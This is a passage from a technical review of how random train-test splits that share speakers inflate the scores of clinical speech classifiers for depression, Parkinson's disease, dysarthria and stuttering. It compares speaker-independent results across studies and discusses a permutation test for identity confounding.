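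One study trained random forests on data from 2, 10 or 30 people, using 2, 10 or 30 cross-validation folds, and repeated each test 100 times. Under a random split, the error was about 2% with two people and did not change significantly with more people or more folds.

When the model was tested on new people, its error depended on how many people it had trained on. With two people and two folds, each model trained on one person and was tested on the other, and the error was 27%. With thirty people, the error fell to 9% with two folds and to about 7% with thirty folds, where each model trained on 29 people. The random split still gave less than a third of the thirty-fold error.

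This gap cannot come from identity confounding in the strict sense, because each person had all six labels. More likely, people move in their own ways, so a model trained on someone climbing stairs can more easily recognise the same person climbing stairs again. Adjacent windows from one walk are also very similar. The same could happen when speech labels change within a speaker, as in the clips of dysarthria during brain surgery. A model trained on a patient's normal speech has an advantage with that patient that it would not have with a new one.

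### What stays the same across a speaker's recordings

Speech is especially prone to identity confounding because much of a voice stays the same from one recording to the next. In *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the signal that identify a speaker. They separated recordings into pitch and spectral envelope, the overall pattern of strong and weak frequencies that the throat and mouth produce. They combined one speaker's pitch with another's envelope, then used a network trained to tell voices apart to measure how similar the result was to the original speaker. Keeping the envelope preserved 79% of the original similarity, while keeping only the pitch preserved 26%. The gap was smaller with a second network (92% against 82%). Removing pitch from a set of voice measures would therefore leave much of the information that identifies the speaker.

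These cues survive large changes in how someone speaks. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to identify 91 actors from speech in all but one emotion, then tested it on the missing emotion. It was right 89% of the time on average and 75% of the time for anger, the hardest emotion, compared with about 1% for guessing. Among 100 English speakers, a classifier given only unvoiced sounds, which have no pitch, was right 71% of the time. But a classifier trained on the read speech of 100 people identified only 24% of sung segments. Clinical recordings usually differ much less than speech and song do, since researchers tend to ask for the same task each time.

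Listening is a poor way to check whether a recording still identifies its speaker. Listeners heard almost no resemblance between two recordings of the same person when only frequencies above 8 kHz remained, rating their similarity 1.24 on a scale from 1 to 5. But a classifier given only the 20 to 24 kHz band, which is above the range of human hearing, identified the right speaker among 100 people half the time. Networks such as wav2vec 2.0 usually receive audio with nothing above 8 kHz, so this finding matters mainly for acoustic features computed from full-quality recordings.

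People can also be recognised by their habits of speech. Franzreb, Teixeira and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Parkinson's Disease Detection in Anonymized Speech*, converted Spanish recordings into other people's voices while largely preserving timing and the rise and fall of pitch. They then tested whether a speaker recogniser could tell if two recordings came from the same person. They measured its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects pairs equally often. After conversion, this rate was between 10% and 25%, far better than the 50% expected from guessing. In one dataset it stayed below 40% even after software had transcribed the speech and read the text aloud in a synthetic voice. Some of these speakers had read the same sentences as each other, so the recogniser may have been using consistent errors in the transcripts.

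Recordings can also carry traces of the room and the microphone. Wang, Qian and Yu (2025), in *What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?*, could identify which of six handsets had made a recording using embeddings designed to represent only the speaker. Jouaiti and Ma inferred the recording site in a stuttering dataset with an F1 of up to 0.89. If patients record themselves at home, each with their own phone, the sound of the phone can link all of one person's recordings, whereas a microphone shared by a whole clinic does not identify anyone by itself.

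### Identifying speakers in clinical recordings

In the two Parkinson's datasets that Franzreb and colleagues used, a speaker recogniser told patients apart about as accurately as healthy speakers, even though illness changes voices and may make patients sound more alike. On the original recordings, the equal error rate was between 0% and 1.6% for patients and between 0.9% and 1.8% for healthy speakers. The recogniser had trained on other people's speech, with no Parkinson's data. For the free-speech task, each pair consisted of two halves of one recording. This is an easy test of whether a voice identifies someone, but it closely resembles a random split of segments from a single interview.

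Tayebi Arasteh, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of speech pathology on automatic speaker verification*, studied a much larger German collection of adults and children with several speech and voice disorders. The system's equal error rate was 0.89% with 2,064 speakers for training and 517 for testing. In comparisons between groups of 85 adults, the rate was 2.9% for speakers with dysarthria and 3.1% for healthy speakers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with voice disorders were slightly easier to identify, with a rate of 2.4%. Patients' intelligibility had almost no relation to how well the system recognised them.

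How easily a model can recognise a speaker depends heavily on the speaking task. In *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets*, Wiepert, Malin and colleagues tried to match recordings from 55 patients to a reference set of about 500, with five people in both sets. When the reference recordings were sentences and the new ones were sustained vowels, the system made 98.5 false matches for every correct one. When both were sustained vowels, it made 0.39. A held "aah" is therefore little help in recognising a person's conversational speech, but it is easy to match to another "aah" from the same person. Many Parkinson's datasets consist of such repeated vowels.

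Wiepert and colleagues also used interviews with celebrities to show that identification becomes less reliable as the number of speakers grows. At 100,000 comparisons between voices, there were 0.02 false matches for every correct one, but at six million there were 1.41. They were studying privacy, and concluded that the practical risk of identifying patients in shared data appears small. But their result also suggests that random splits are a particular problem in small datasets, because a model trained on a few dozen speakers has very few voices to confuse. Saeb and colleagues' simulation likewise gave the widest gap when there were few speakers.

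### Speaker identity in learned embeddings

The networks that produce learned embeddings preserve a lot of information about the speaker. *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven of them. The researchers averaged each network's output over a recording, as Yeh and colleagues did for depression, and trained a small classifier to identify which of 1,327 people was speaking. Accuracy ranged from 75% to 99.5% across the networks, whereas random guessing would be right less than 0.1% of the time. It was 84.5% for the smaller version of wav2vec 2.0 and 96.5% for the larger one. The test set had only 200 recordings. The speakers also came from several collections, so differences in recording conditions may have helped the classifier.

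Even a heavily compressed embedding can identify people in a small group. Zhou and colleagues reduced the wav2vec 2.0 embedding to eight numbers and still identified the right speaker among 20 people 82% of the time. A small clinical dataset has about as many speakers, and its classifier usually receives hundreds of numbers per recording.

Choosing a different layer of the network does not reliably solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues found the most speaker information in the early layers. In one test with 98 speakers, speaker identification accuracy fell from about 97% in the first layers of a network called WavLM to about 76% in the last ones, still far above chance. Chiu and colleagues found that in several larger networks, speaker information fell in the middle layers and then rose again.

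An embedding that identifies the speaker may also contain real signs of illness. In the surgery recordings, Kanthila and colleagues found that adding a single wav2vec 2.0 layer improved the detection of dysarthria in new patients by 5 to 6%. They argue that the conventional acoustic measures mostly captured identity and failed to transfer to new speakers. Avoiding embeddings therefore does not prevent identity confounding.

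The most direct evidence for clinical models comes from Yeh and colleagues, who measured how well their depression models could identify speakers. When the training and test sets shared speakers, the standard wav2vec 2.0 models identified the speaker among 38 people with 91% to 96% accuracy, compared with 2.6% for guessing. Accuracy was 96% even when the pretrained network was left unchanged, so it already contained information about speaker identity before any training on depression. Models that combined a related network, XLS-R, with 88 acoustic measures identified the speaker only 5% to 10% of the time. This is surprising because those measures include pitch, and the speaker classifier may have failed to find information that was present.

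## How much do reported scores change with the split?

Comparing scores from separate papers rarely shows the effect of a split, because the papers usually also differ in their models, features and excluded recordings. A fair comparison keeps the data and the model fixed and changes only which speakers are in the training set. Few clinical speech studies do this completely. A study of depression comes closest, and comparisons for Parkinson's disease, dysarthria and stuttering are looser.

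### Depression: one test set, two training sets

Random and speaker-independent splits normally use different test recordings, so one score may be lower only because its recordings are harder. Yeh and colleagues avoided this by testing every model on the same 714 segments from DAIC-WOZ, which were half the segments from 38 randomly chosen test speakers. In the speaker-independent condition, they trained on 5,117 segments from the other 151 speakers.

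For the overlap condition, they replaced 714 of those training segments, chosen at random, with the unused half of each of the 38 test speakers' segments. Both training sets therefore had 5,117 segments and differed in only about one in seven. On average, each test speaker had 19 segments in the overlap training set and 19 in the test set.

This alone raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model from 58.74% to 97.65%, reducing its errors from about 295 segments to about 17. In the fine-tuned model, training on depression data adjusted both the network and the classifier on top of it, whereas in a "frozen" version it adjusted only the classifier.

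Yeh and colleagues tested three designs, both frozen and fine-tuned, and trained each version with and without an extra "adversarial" step intended to remove speaker information. The table gives the accuracy of the twelve resulting models.

| Model | Standard, new speakers | Standard, shared speakers | Adversarial, new speakers | Adversarial, shared speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, last layer, frozen | 54.1% | 76.8% | 57.6% | 75.9% |
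| wav2vec 2.0, last layer, fine-tuned | 58.7% | 97.7% | 62.4% | 94.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0, all layers, frozen | 64.5% | 76.3% | 55.9% | 79.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0, all layers, fine-tuned | 70.3% | 98.3% | 66.6% | 96.5% |
| XLS-R with 88 acoustic measures, frozen | 57.3% | 62.3% | 59.4% | 67.1% |
| XLS-R with 88 acoustic measures, fine-tuned | 58.7% | 67.0% | 54.8% | 54.8% |

Eleven of the twelve did better when the test speakers were also in training. The exception, the fine-tuned XLS-R model with adversarial training, scored 54.76% in both conditions, with an F1 of 0.7077 both times. These scores fit a model that gives every segment the same label. If a share p of the test segments has that label, the model's accuracy is p, and its F1 for that class is

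F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

With p = 0.5476, this gives 0.7077. The baseline for this test set is therefore probably 54.76% (391 of 714 segments), rather than the 70% for all 189 speakers.

A score of 58.74% is a much smaller improvement over that baseline than over 50%. The model labelled about 28 more segments correctly than a constant answer would. The average test speaker has 19 segments, so getting one or two more speakers right could account for the whole advantage. The frozen version of the same model did slightly worse than the constant answer. The best result on new speakers was 70.31%, from the fine-tuned model that used all layers of wav2vec 2.0.

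Accuracy is safer than F1 for comparing these models. Yeh and colleagues label their F1 scores as macro F1, but a constant answer on this test set has a macro F1 of only 0.35. The 0.7077 is the F1 of one class. Four of the other 22 F1 scores also cannot be macro F1, because they are higher than the accuracy. Suppose a model makes e errors in n answers and gets a right in one class and d right in the other. Then

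macro F1 = a / (2a + e) + d / (2d + e)

For a given number of errors, macro F1 is largest when a and d are equal, and it then equals the accuracy, (n − e) / n. With two classes, macro F1 can therefore never exceed accuracy. The accuracies of 58.74% and 97.65% are consistent with this limit, since their F1 scores are lower, at 0.5624 and 0.9763.

Speaker overlap also affected how much each change to a model appeared to help. Fine-tuning the last-layer wav2vec 2.0 model raised accuracy by 21 points when the training and test sets shared speakers, but by only 5 when the test speakers were new. Adversarial training raised the frozen all-layers model's accuracy by 3 points with overlap and lowered it by 9 without. A researcher who used the overlapping split to decide whether to use adversarial training would have picked the worse version for new patients.

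### The limited effect of adversarial training

The adversarial step is a domain-adversarial neural network. It adds a second classifier that tries to name the speaker from the same internal numbers that the depression classifier receives. The speaker classifier learns in the usual way, but a "gradient reversal layer" flips the sign of the correction it passes back to the shared part of the model. If θ stands for the shared weights, each training step of size η changes them by

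θ ← θ − η (∂L_depression/∂θ − λ ∂L_speaker/∂θ)

L_depression and L_speaker are the errors of the two classifiers, and λ sets the strength of the reversal. Training adjusts the shared weights to lower the depression error and raise the speaker error. Ideally, the features they produce are then useful for detecting depression but not for recognising speakers.

Adversarial training left plenty of speaker information in the models. Yeh and colleagues found that it reduced speaker identification from 91% to 67% in the fine-tuned last-layer wav2vec 2.0 model, still far above chance. When the training and test sets shared speakers, that model's accuracy on depression fell only slightly, from 97.65% to 94.78%. In the other three wav2vec 2.0 models, speaker identification was still 89% to 94% after adversarial training.

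The step did not reliably help with new speakers either. It raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points in three of the six models and lowered it by 4 to 9 points in the other three. The test set was a single random draw of 38 speakers, so changes of this size could easily be due to chance.

Having the test speakers in training produced a gap of 39 points in the fine-tuned model. Because both halves of each speaker's segments came from a single interview, we cannot tell how much of the gap came from the speakers' voices and how much from the recording session. To separate the two, researchers would need to record the same people again on another day.

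### Parkinson's disease: changing only the grouping

Datta and Miranda Soberanis ran a similarly strict comparison on the UCI Parkinson's voice data, which has 195 recordings from 32 people. Both versions used five-fold cross-validation repeated ten times, the same model, and the same weighting of patients and healthy speakers. The only planned difference was whether a speaker's recordings had to stay in one fold.

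The model was an elastic-net logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the 22 voice measures and penalizes large weights, shrinking some to zero. It is much less flexible than a fine-tuned neural network, but its score still rose with speaker overlap. The AUROC, computed from all the out-of-fold predictions together, was 0.892 with random folds and 0.693 with grouped folds. Resampling whole speakers gives a 95% interval of 0.087 to 0.330 for the difference. The interval excludes zero, but the size of the difference is very uncertain, which is unsurprising with only eight healthy speakers.

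An AUROC of 0.693 is clearly above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and Datta and Miranda Soberanis conclude that the published voice results on this dataset are inflated rather than spurious. The model lost about half of its apparent advantage over guessing when tested on new speakers, whereas the fine-tuned depression model, which scored 58.74%, lost about nine tenths.

Their abstract gives a different pair of scores, 0.892 for the random split and 0.780 for the speaker-independent split, from a less closely matched comparison. For the random split, they trained on 70% of the recordings, repeated the split 20 times and did not weight the classes. For the speaker-independent split, they divided the data once into five grouped folds, so each model trained on about 80% of the data, and they weighted the classes. The random-split score is 0.892 in both comparisons, but it comes from different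 procedures.

The speaker-independent scores differ mainly because of how Datta and Miranda Soberanis divided the speakers and combined the folds. Averaging over the five folds of one division gives 0.780, averaging over the folds of ten divisions gives 0.723, and pooling the predictions gives 0.693. The 0.780 score ranged from 0.76 to 0.81 depending on the order in which the software handled speakers with equal numbers of recordings. The looser comparison happened to make the gap look smaller, 0.112 instead of 0.200.

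The choice of score can also make a gap look smaller. In the looser comparison, the area under the precision-recall curve fell only from 0.960 to 0.929. This measure is higher when a model ranks patients' recordings near the top. Because about three quarters of the recordings come from patients, even a random ranking would score about 0.75.

### Parkinson's severity at home

On the telemonitoring data, Datta and Miranda Soberanis predicted each recording's total UPDRS score from 16 acoustic measures, age and sex. They again used a linear regression with the same kind of penalty and changed only the grouping. R-squared fell from 0.105 with random folds to −0.037 with grouped folds. When they repeated the grouping with five random divisions of the 42 patients and pooled the predictions, R-squared was 0.106 with random folds and −0.065 with grouped folds (95% interval for the difference, 0.138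 to 0.225).

In this case, speaker overlap made a useless model appear to work slightly. With random folds, the model's mean absolute error was 8.30 points on the UPDRS scale. With new patients, Datta and Miranda Soberanis report errors of 8.86 and 9.12 points from two analyses, one just below and one just above the 8.91 points obtained by always predicting the average. The split changed the error by less than one point because the model was inaccurate either way.

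The gap is probably this small because the model is linear. A linear model can learn that older patients tend to have higher scores, but it cannot store a separate answer for each of 42 people. A more flexible model could, and this would help it with random folds because the dataset has about 140 recordings per patient and labels that barely change from day to day. Datta and Miranda Soberanis tried a random forest only with grouped folds, where its R-squared was −0.483. It had evidently learned a lot about the training patients that was wrong for new ones. Their results don't show how well it would have done with random folds, but its R-squared would very likely have been higher than 0.105.

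### Smartphone recordings from 424 people

A gap caused only by having very few speakers should nearly vanish in a larger group. Tougui and colleagues used recordings from mPower, a Parkinson's disease study run entirely through a phone app. They selected 212 people with the disease and 212 without, matched for age and sex, and kept two recordings of each person saying "aaah" for ten seconds.

A support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin, had an accuracy of 73.5% in random ten-fold cross-validation and 62.3% in grouped ten-fold cross-validation. The groups were equal in size, so guessing would give 50%. Repeating the folds or holding out one item at a time changed these figures by less than one point:

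| What the researchers held out | By recording | By speaker |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten folds | 73.54% | 62.26% |
| One of ten folds, repeated five times | 73.53% | 63.13% |
| One item or one speaker | 73.75% | 62.68% |

Changing the unit of the split changed the score by about 11 points, while the number of folds and repeats had little effect on it.

Each speaker contributed two recordings, but the models probably received more than two samples per speaker. Tougui and colleagues computed their acoustic measures over four-second windows, and their data table has 4,926 rows, or nearly 12 per speaker. The running times also suggest this, since holding out one item at a time took 6 hours and 16 minutes, about 12 times as long as the 31 minutes for holding out one speaker at a time. The random split could therefore have put windows from the same ten-second vowel in both the training and test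 sets.

They also set aside a third of the data before any cross-validation, once by speaker and once by recording. On the held-out speakers, the support vector machine's accuracy was about 53%, which was about 20 points lower than in random cross-validation and about 10 points lower than in grouped cross-validation. For a random forest, random cross-validation overestimated performance on held-out speakers by more than 25 points, while grouped cross-validation was within about 3 points.

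When the held-out set was a random sample of recordings, the random cross-validation score was within 1 or 2 points of the held-out score. This agreement was misleading because most speakers in the held-out set were also in the training set. A separate test set does not reveal an inflated score if the researcher splits the data by recording rather than by speaker.

### Severity of dysarthria

The widest gaps outside depression come from research on grading dysarthria severity, where models usually choose between three or four levels. Each speaker in these datasets has a fixed severity label. UA-Speech has 15 speakers with dysarthria who each read 765 words. *Enhancing Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Severity Classification with DSSCNet and Cross-Corpus Adaptation* lists five speakers at the mildest level, three at each of the next two, and four at the most severe. A model that always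 chose the mildest level would be right for a third of the speakers.

An often-cited result on UA-Speech is 97.4% accuracy for speakers in the training set and 53.9% for new speakers, from a support vector machine that used the output of DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text engine. *Automated Dysarthria Severity Classification* (2022) found nearly the same gap with a neural network that used i-vectors, which are compact summaries of each recording. Accuracy was 93.97% with shared speakers and 49.22% with new ones.

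Both comparisons change more than the speakers. The DSSCNet paper says that, for the test on known speakers, the DeepSpeech model was trained on common words and tested on uncommon ones, so the test words were new to it. The scheme behind the 53.9% is also unclear. *Speaker-Independent Dysarthria Severity Classification using Self-Supervised Transformers and Multi-Task Learning* describes it as a leave-one-subject-out result. The DSSCNet paper attributes it to tests with one speaker from each severity level, and gives 65.2% for leave-one-subject-out. If the DSSCNet paper is right, the gap is 44 points when testing on one speaker per severity level and 32 with leave-one-subject-out. Leaving out only one speaker keeps more people in training, which matters a great deal when there are only 15.

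Newer models do better on new speakers but still score far below models tested on speakers who were also in the training set. In the multi-task paper, a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model scored 64.8% on UA-Speech under leave-one-subject-out, with test words that were also absent from training. The paper's own method, which trains the network to treat two speakers with the same severity as similar even when they say different words, scored 70.5%. With this method, a classifier's accuracy at identifying speakers from the embeddings fell from 70% to 38%. The 5.7-point gain over the fine-tuned model is larger than any that Yeh and colleagues got from adversarial training, but it comes from only 15 speakers.

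Much of the remaining difficulty comes from speakers in the two middle severity levels. The fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model classified 93% to 98% of words correctly for the five mildest speakers and 78% to 92% for the four most severe, but only 8% to 32% for the six in between. Holding out one of those six leaves only two speakers at that level in the training data. This gives the model little basis for recognising the level in a third speaker, so it may do badly even if it doesn't rely on speaker identity.

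TORGO shows the same problem more starkly. It has three speakers with low severity, two with medium and three with high. The DSSCNet paper held out one speaker from each level, which left only one medium speaker for training. The model correctly classified 4% of the held-out medium speaker's recordings. Pretraining on UA-Speech raised that figure to 71% and overall accuracy from 56.8% to 75.8%. *Comparative analysis of GAN-based augmentation pipelines for Parkinson's hypokinetic dysarthria severity detection* cites accuracies above 95% on both datasets from tests that share speakers or split by utterance. Pretraining on more speakers greatly narrowed the gap between 56.8% and such scores, so part of the gap comes from having too few speakers in the training data.

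The same paper offers a cleaner comparison, because it tests one type of neural network under both schemes. The data are held vowels from 50 Spanish-speaking patients with Parkinson's disease, 30 with low and 20 with high speech severity. Over repeated tests, mean accuracy was 73.0% when the training and test data shared speakers and 53.1% when the test speakers were new. Always answering "low" would be right for 60% of the patients, so the network beat this baseline only when speakers were shared.

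The paper's main subject is whether artificial recordings or images can make up for the shortage of high-severity examples. The better of its two methods added 3.4 points of accuracy when the training and test sets shared speakers and 3.3 points when the test speakers were new. Switching between these splits changed accuracy by 17 to 21 points. Artificial images did better with shared speakers (76.5% against 73.0%), but artificial speech did slightly better with new ones (56.5% against 55.5%). The one-point difference for new speakers is too small to mean much, but the paper's most favourable result for artificial images depends on speaker overlap.

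### Stuttering: a much smaller gap

*The Influence of Dataset Partitioning on Dysfluency Detection Systems* (Bayerl, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) compared splits of SEP-28k, a dataset of about 28,000 three-second clips from eight podcasts about stuttering. The labels describe each clip rather than the speaker, and cover five kinds of disfluency: blocks, interjections such as "um", prolonged sounds, repeated sounds and repeated words.

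The dataset originally had no speaker labels, so the first comparison was between random cross-validation and holding out one podcast at a time. Two podcasts with the same host counted as one. The model was a support vector machine using embeddings from a frozen wav2vec 2.0 network.

| Disfluency | F1, random ten-fold | F1, new podcast | F1 from labelling every clip positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
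| Interjections | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Prolonged sounds | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Repeated sounds | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Repeated words | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.15 |

The last column follows from how common each disfluency is in the whole dataset. The average gap between random folds and new podcasts is about 0.05, though the score for prolonged sounds was slightly higher on new podcasts. A small neural network on the same embeddings had a similar average gap. Its F1 for blocks was 0.22 with random folds and 0.19 on new podcasts, no better than calling every clip a block, so its small gap on blocks doesn't mean it works well for new speakers.

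Some of the difference between these splits comes from factors other than the speakers. A new podcast also has different recording equipment and a different rate of stuttering, and F1 tends to be higher when the positive class is more common. Repeated sounds occur in 29% of clips in one podcast, where their F1 was 0.70, and in under 2% of clips in another, where it was 0.19. This spread is far larger than any gap between the schemes. The amount of training data also varied, because the two podcasts with the same host provide nearly half of all clips.

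Bayerl and colleagues then grouped the clips by voice to create approximate speaker labels. They found about 500 speakers, but four hosts accounted for 59% of the clips. In one speaker-independent split, they trained only on those four hosts and tested on other people. The F1 for repeated words was 0.51, almost the same as with random folds. The drop to 0.41 on new podcasts may therefore be due more to the choice of podcasts than to testing on unseen speakers. The speaker labels are imperfect, since some hosts appear as guests on other podcasts, so a little overlap probably remained.

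Bayerl and colleagues describe the scores from random folds as only "slightly optimistic" but still recommend speaker-independent splits. They also warn that results varied so much between podcasts that researchers could pick a favourable split to report.

### What the size of the gap depends on

The table lists the main comparisons. "Constant answer" is the score from giving the same output every time. The gaps are measured in different metrics, so comparing each result with its constant answer is more useful than ranking the gaps by size.

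| Dataset | Speakers | Label | Splits compared | Shared speakers → new speakers | Constant answer | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ (Yeh and colleagues) | 189 | Fixed | Half of each test speaker's segments in training, or none | Accuracy 97.7% → 58.7% | 54.8% | Overlap also shared the interview |
| UCI Parkinson's voice data (Datta and Miranda Soberanis) | 32 | Fixed | Random or grouped five-fold | AUROC 0.892 → 0.693 | 0.5 | Make-up of the folds |
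| UCI telemonitoring (Datta and Miranda Soberanis) | 42 | Changes slowly | Random or grouped five-fold | R² 0.105 → −0.037 | About 0 | Number of repeats |
| mPower (Tougui and colleagues) | 424 | Fixed | Random or grouped ten-fold | Accuracy 73.5% → 62.3% | 50% | Overlap probably shared windows of one recording |
| Spanish vowels (*Comparative analysis of GAN-based augmentation pipelines*) | 50 | Fixed | Shared speakers or grouped five-fold | Accuracy 73.0% → 53.1% | 60% | Test recordings |
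| UA-Speech (DeepSpeech model) | 15 | Fixed | Shared speakers with new words, or new speakers | Accuracy 97.4% → 53.9% | 25% to 33% | Number of training speakers, possibly words |
| UA-Speech (*Automated Dysarthria Severity Classification*) | 15 | Fixed | Shared or new speakers | Accuracy 94.0% → 49.2% | 25% to 33% | Number of training speakers |
| SEP-28k, repeated words (Bayerl and colleagues) | About 500 | Varies by clip | Random ten-fold or new podcast | F1 0.52 → 0.41 | 0.15 | Podcast, rate of stuttering, amount of training data |

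The gap in scores between splits seems to depend heavily on how flexible the model is, and the evidence is fairly good because it comes from comparisons within a dataset. With the last layer of wav2vec 2.0, the gap on DAIC-WOZ was 23 points for the frozen model and 39 for the fine-tuned one. Both models contained enough information to identify over 90% of the speakers, so the difference probably comes from how well they could link each speaker to a label. In Tougui and colleagues' data, the random forest also had a larger gap than the support vector machine.

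The type of label probably matters too. Whenever changing the split removed at least half of a model's advantage over the constant answer, or nearly half for mPower, the label was fixed or changed slowly. For stuttering, where the label varied from clip to clip, most of the advantage remained. This fits the explanation that a model can infer a fixed label by recognising the speaker. But SEP-28k also has more speakers than the other datasets, and Bayerl and colleagues used only frozen embeddings, so the type of label may not be the only reason.

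The effect of the number of speakers is less certain. The two UA-Speech comparisons have the fewest speakers and among the widest gaps, and the gap for 424 people is much narrower, as Saeb and colleagues' simulation suggests. But DAIC-WOZ has 189 speakers and a gap almost as wide as those on UA-Speech. For severity, the number of speakers at each level may matter more than the total, since the middle levels of UA-Speech have only three speakers each.

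The gap can be small even when each speaker has many recordings. The telemonitoring patients made about 140 each, yet a linear model scored only slightly better when its training data included the patients it was tested on. A small gap also doesn't show that a model is safe to use on new patients. The only depression model with no gap scored exactly as well as it would have by always giving the same answer.

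## Does a gap between splits show that the model has learned the speakers?

A gap between splits shows that part of the random-split score depended on having recordings of the test speakers in the training set, but not why those recordings helped. The model may have linked each voice to a diagnosis, which is identity confounding. It may have learned how a particular person sounds when well and when ill. Or the test speakers may have had unusual voices or symptoms, so that leaving them out of training removed examples the model needed.

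### How far a controlled comparison goes

The evidence that speaker overlap inflated a score is strongest when removing the overlap is the only change and the score drops with several models and several divisions of the speakers. A drop on one division could occur just because the held-out speakers were hard to classify.

Because Yeh and colleagues matched the test segments and the size of the training sets, their 39-point drop can't come from harder test recordings or from less training data. They saw a drop in nearly all their models, but used only one division of the speakers. Datta and Miranda Soberanis tested one model on ten divisions of the speakers in the UCI voice data.

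The matched training sets still differed in their number of speakers, with 189 in the set with overlap and 151 in the set without. A stricter control would add segments from 38 people outside the test set to the set without overlap. A quarter more speakers would probably account for little of the 39-point gap, but this control would measure their effect.

### Little's objection to holding people out

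Little and colleagues set out the main dispute about what the gap means. Max Little based his objection to speaker-independent splits on the assumptions of standard cross-validation, which requires training and test items to be independent and to come from the same distribution. He described a simple model in which a random split meets both conditions:

P(x, y) = Σₛ πₛ P(x, y | s)

We can model the data by choosing a speaker s with probability πₛ for each recording, then drawing the recording x and its label y from that speaker's distribution. The recordings cluster by speaker, but each draw is independent of the others. A random split gives the training and test sets the same mixture of speakers, while a speaker-independent split gives them different speakers and therefore different distributions.

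To support this model, Little used voice data from a Parkinson's telemonitoring study. On the measure he plotted, every patient's values differed significantly from those of the other patients. But one patient's successive recordings were almost uncorrelated, with an average absolute correlation of 0.06. He concluded that holding out a patient creates a mismatch between training and test data, and that the recordings are too weakly dependent on each other to justify it.

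The mismatch could also explain the gap. If only one person in a dataset has a certain pattern of symptoms, holding that person out leaves the model no examples from which to learn the pattern. The model then underfits, meaning it misses a real relationship between voice and illness. In that case, the speaker-independent score may be too low, rather than the random-split score being too high.

### Which new data should the score describe?

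Whether the mismatch is a flaw depends on which speakers Little's sum covers. If it covers only the people in the dataset, new data means more recordings of those people, and a random split estimates the right error. If it covers all patients, independent draws would almost never pick the same person twice, so a dataset with many recordings per patient, like the UCI telemonitoring data, cannot be a set of independent draws from the population a clinic will see.

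The correlation of 0.06 doesn't rule out the relevant kind of dependence either. It measures whether a recording resembles the previous one after allowing for that patient's own average. Two recordings from one patient can still be much more alike than recordings from two patients. In Saeb and colleagues' simulation, b sets how much speakers differ and c how much one speaker's recordings vary. Successive recordings are uncorrelated around the speaker's average by design. But among people with the same diagnosis, the correlation between two recordings of one person is

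b² / (b² + c²)

which is 0.8 if b is 2 and c is 1. Little's check would find no dependence in these data, although a random split with few speakers greatly underestimates the error on new people.

*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* directly tests Little's model on simulated data for 20 people, 13 labelled as patients and 7 as healthy, with 10 to 20 recordings each. Each person had their own average level on the measures, unrelated to their label. The data contained no sign of disease, so no model could be expected to score above an AUROC of 0.5 on new people, but a random forest reached 0.89 under a random split.

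Varoquaux replied that the intended use should still determine the split, even when new patients differ from those in training. Saeb and colleagues made the same point using nose length as an example. A person's nose hardly changes between recordings, so a random split of a small dataset could make nose length appear to diagnose Parkinson's disease.

A later statistical overview, *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023), gives the same advice. It also reports that the expected error on new groups rose as the groups differed more from one another. A model used in a clinic on patients who were not in its training data therefore has to handle the mismatch Little described.

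Little and Varoquaux nevertheless agreed that changing the split can measure the effect of a confound but does not remove it. If all the healthy speakers are younger than the patients, for example, a model can detect age instead of illness and still do well on new speakers. Little suggested trying both splits and treating an unexpected difference between their results as a possible sign of identity confounding. Varoquaux also accepted that holding data out can cause underfitting.

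Saeb and colleagues conceded that random splits need not inflate the score if the model cannot learn the differences between speakers. They also noted that held-out people represent future patients only if researchers recruited participants at random from the target population. Their main remaining disagreement with Little was about what researchers should do first. Little wanted researchers to find and fix the confound, while Saeb and colleagues urged them to stop using random splits for diagnosis.

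### Shuffling the diagnoses by speaker

Researchers can test for identity confounding by assigning speakers arbitrary diagnoses. A model that can still predict these diagnoses must be relying largely on the speakers' identities. Chaibub Neto and colleagues based a permutation test on this idea, comparing the real score with scores after the diagnoses are shuffled among speakers.

They illustrate it with eight people, four with the disease and four without, who each provide two recordings. The shuffle reassigns diagnoses to whole people, so both of a person's recordings always have the same label. Their first shuffle gives:

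| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real label | Case | Case | Case | Case | Control | Control | Control | Control |
| Shuffled label | Case | Control | Control | Case | Case | Control | Control | Case |

Two of the four new "cases" and two of the four new "controls" have the disease, so detecting it would not help a model predict these labels. But each person has one recording in the training set and one in the test set. A model that recognises person 2 can learn the label "control" from the training recording and predict it for the test recording.

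For a real dataset, the procedure is:

1. Split the recordings at random into training and test sets.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses among speakers, giving all of a speaker's recordings the same new label.
3. Train the model on the shuffled training labels and score it on the shuffled test labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, usually 1,000 in their analyses, with the same split.
5. Compare the resulting scores with the score from the real diagnoses.

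The shuffled scores form the null distribution, which shows how well the model does when it cannot learn the disease. If the distribution centres near an AUROC of 0.5, there is little identity confounding. A higher centre means the model can recognise a speaker and apply the label from that person's other recordings. Underfitting cannot explain a high shuffled score, because the shuffled labels contain no pattern of disease for the model to miss. Under a speaker-independent split, the shuffled scores centre on 0.5, because a test speaker's new label is unrelated to anything in training.

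If the real score is well above the shuffled scores, the model has learned something about the diagnosis beyond who is speaking. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one.

### Voice and tapping in the mPower study

Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to voice recordings from mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. They chose 11 men with the disease and 11 men without it, matched for age, who had each made at least 100 recordings. They used 13 voice measures from each recording as input to a random forest.

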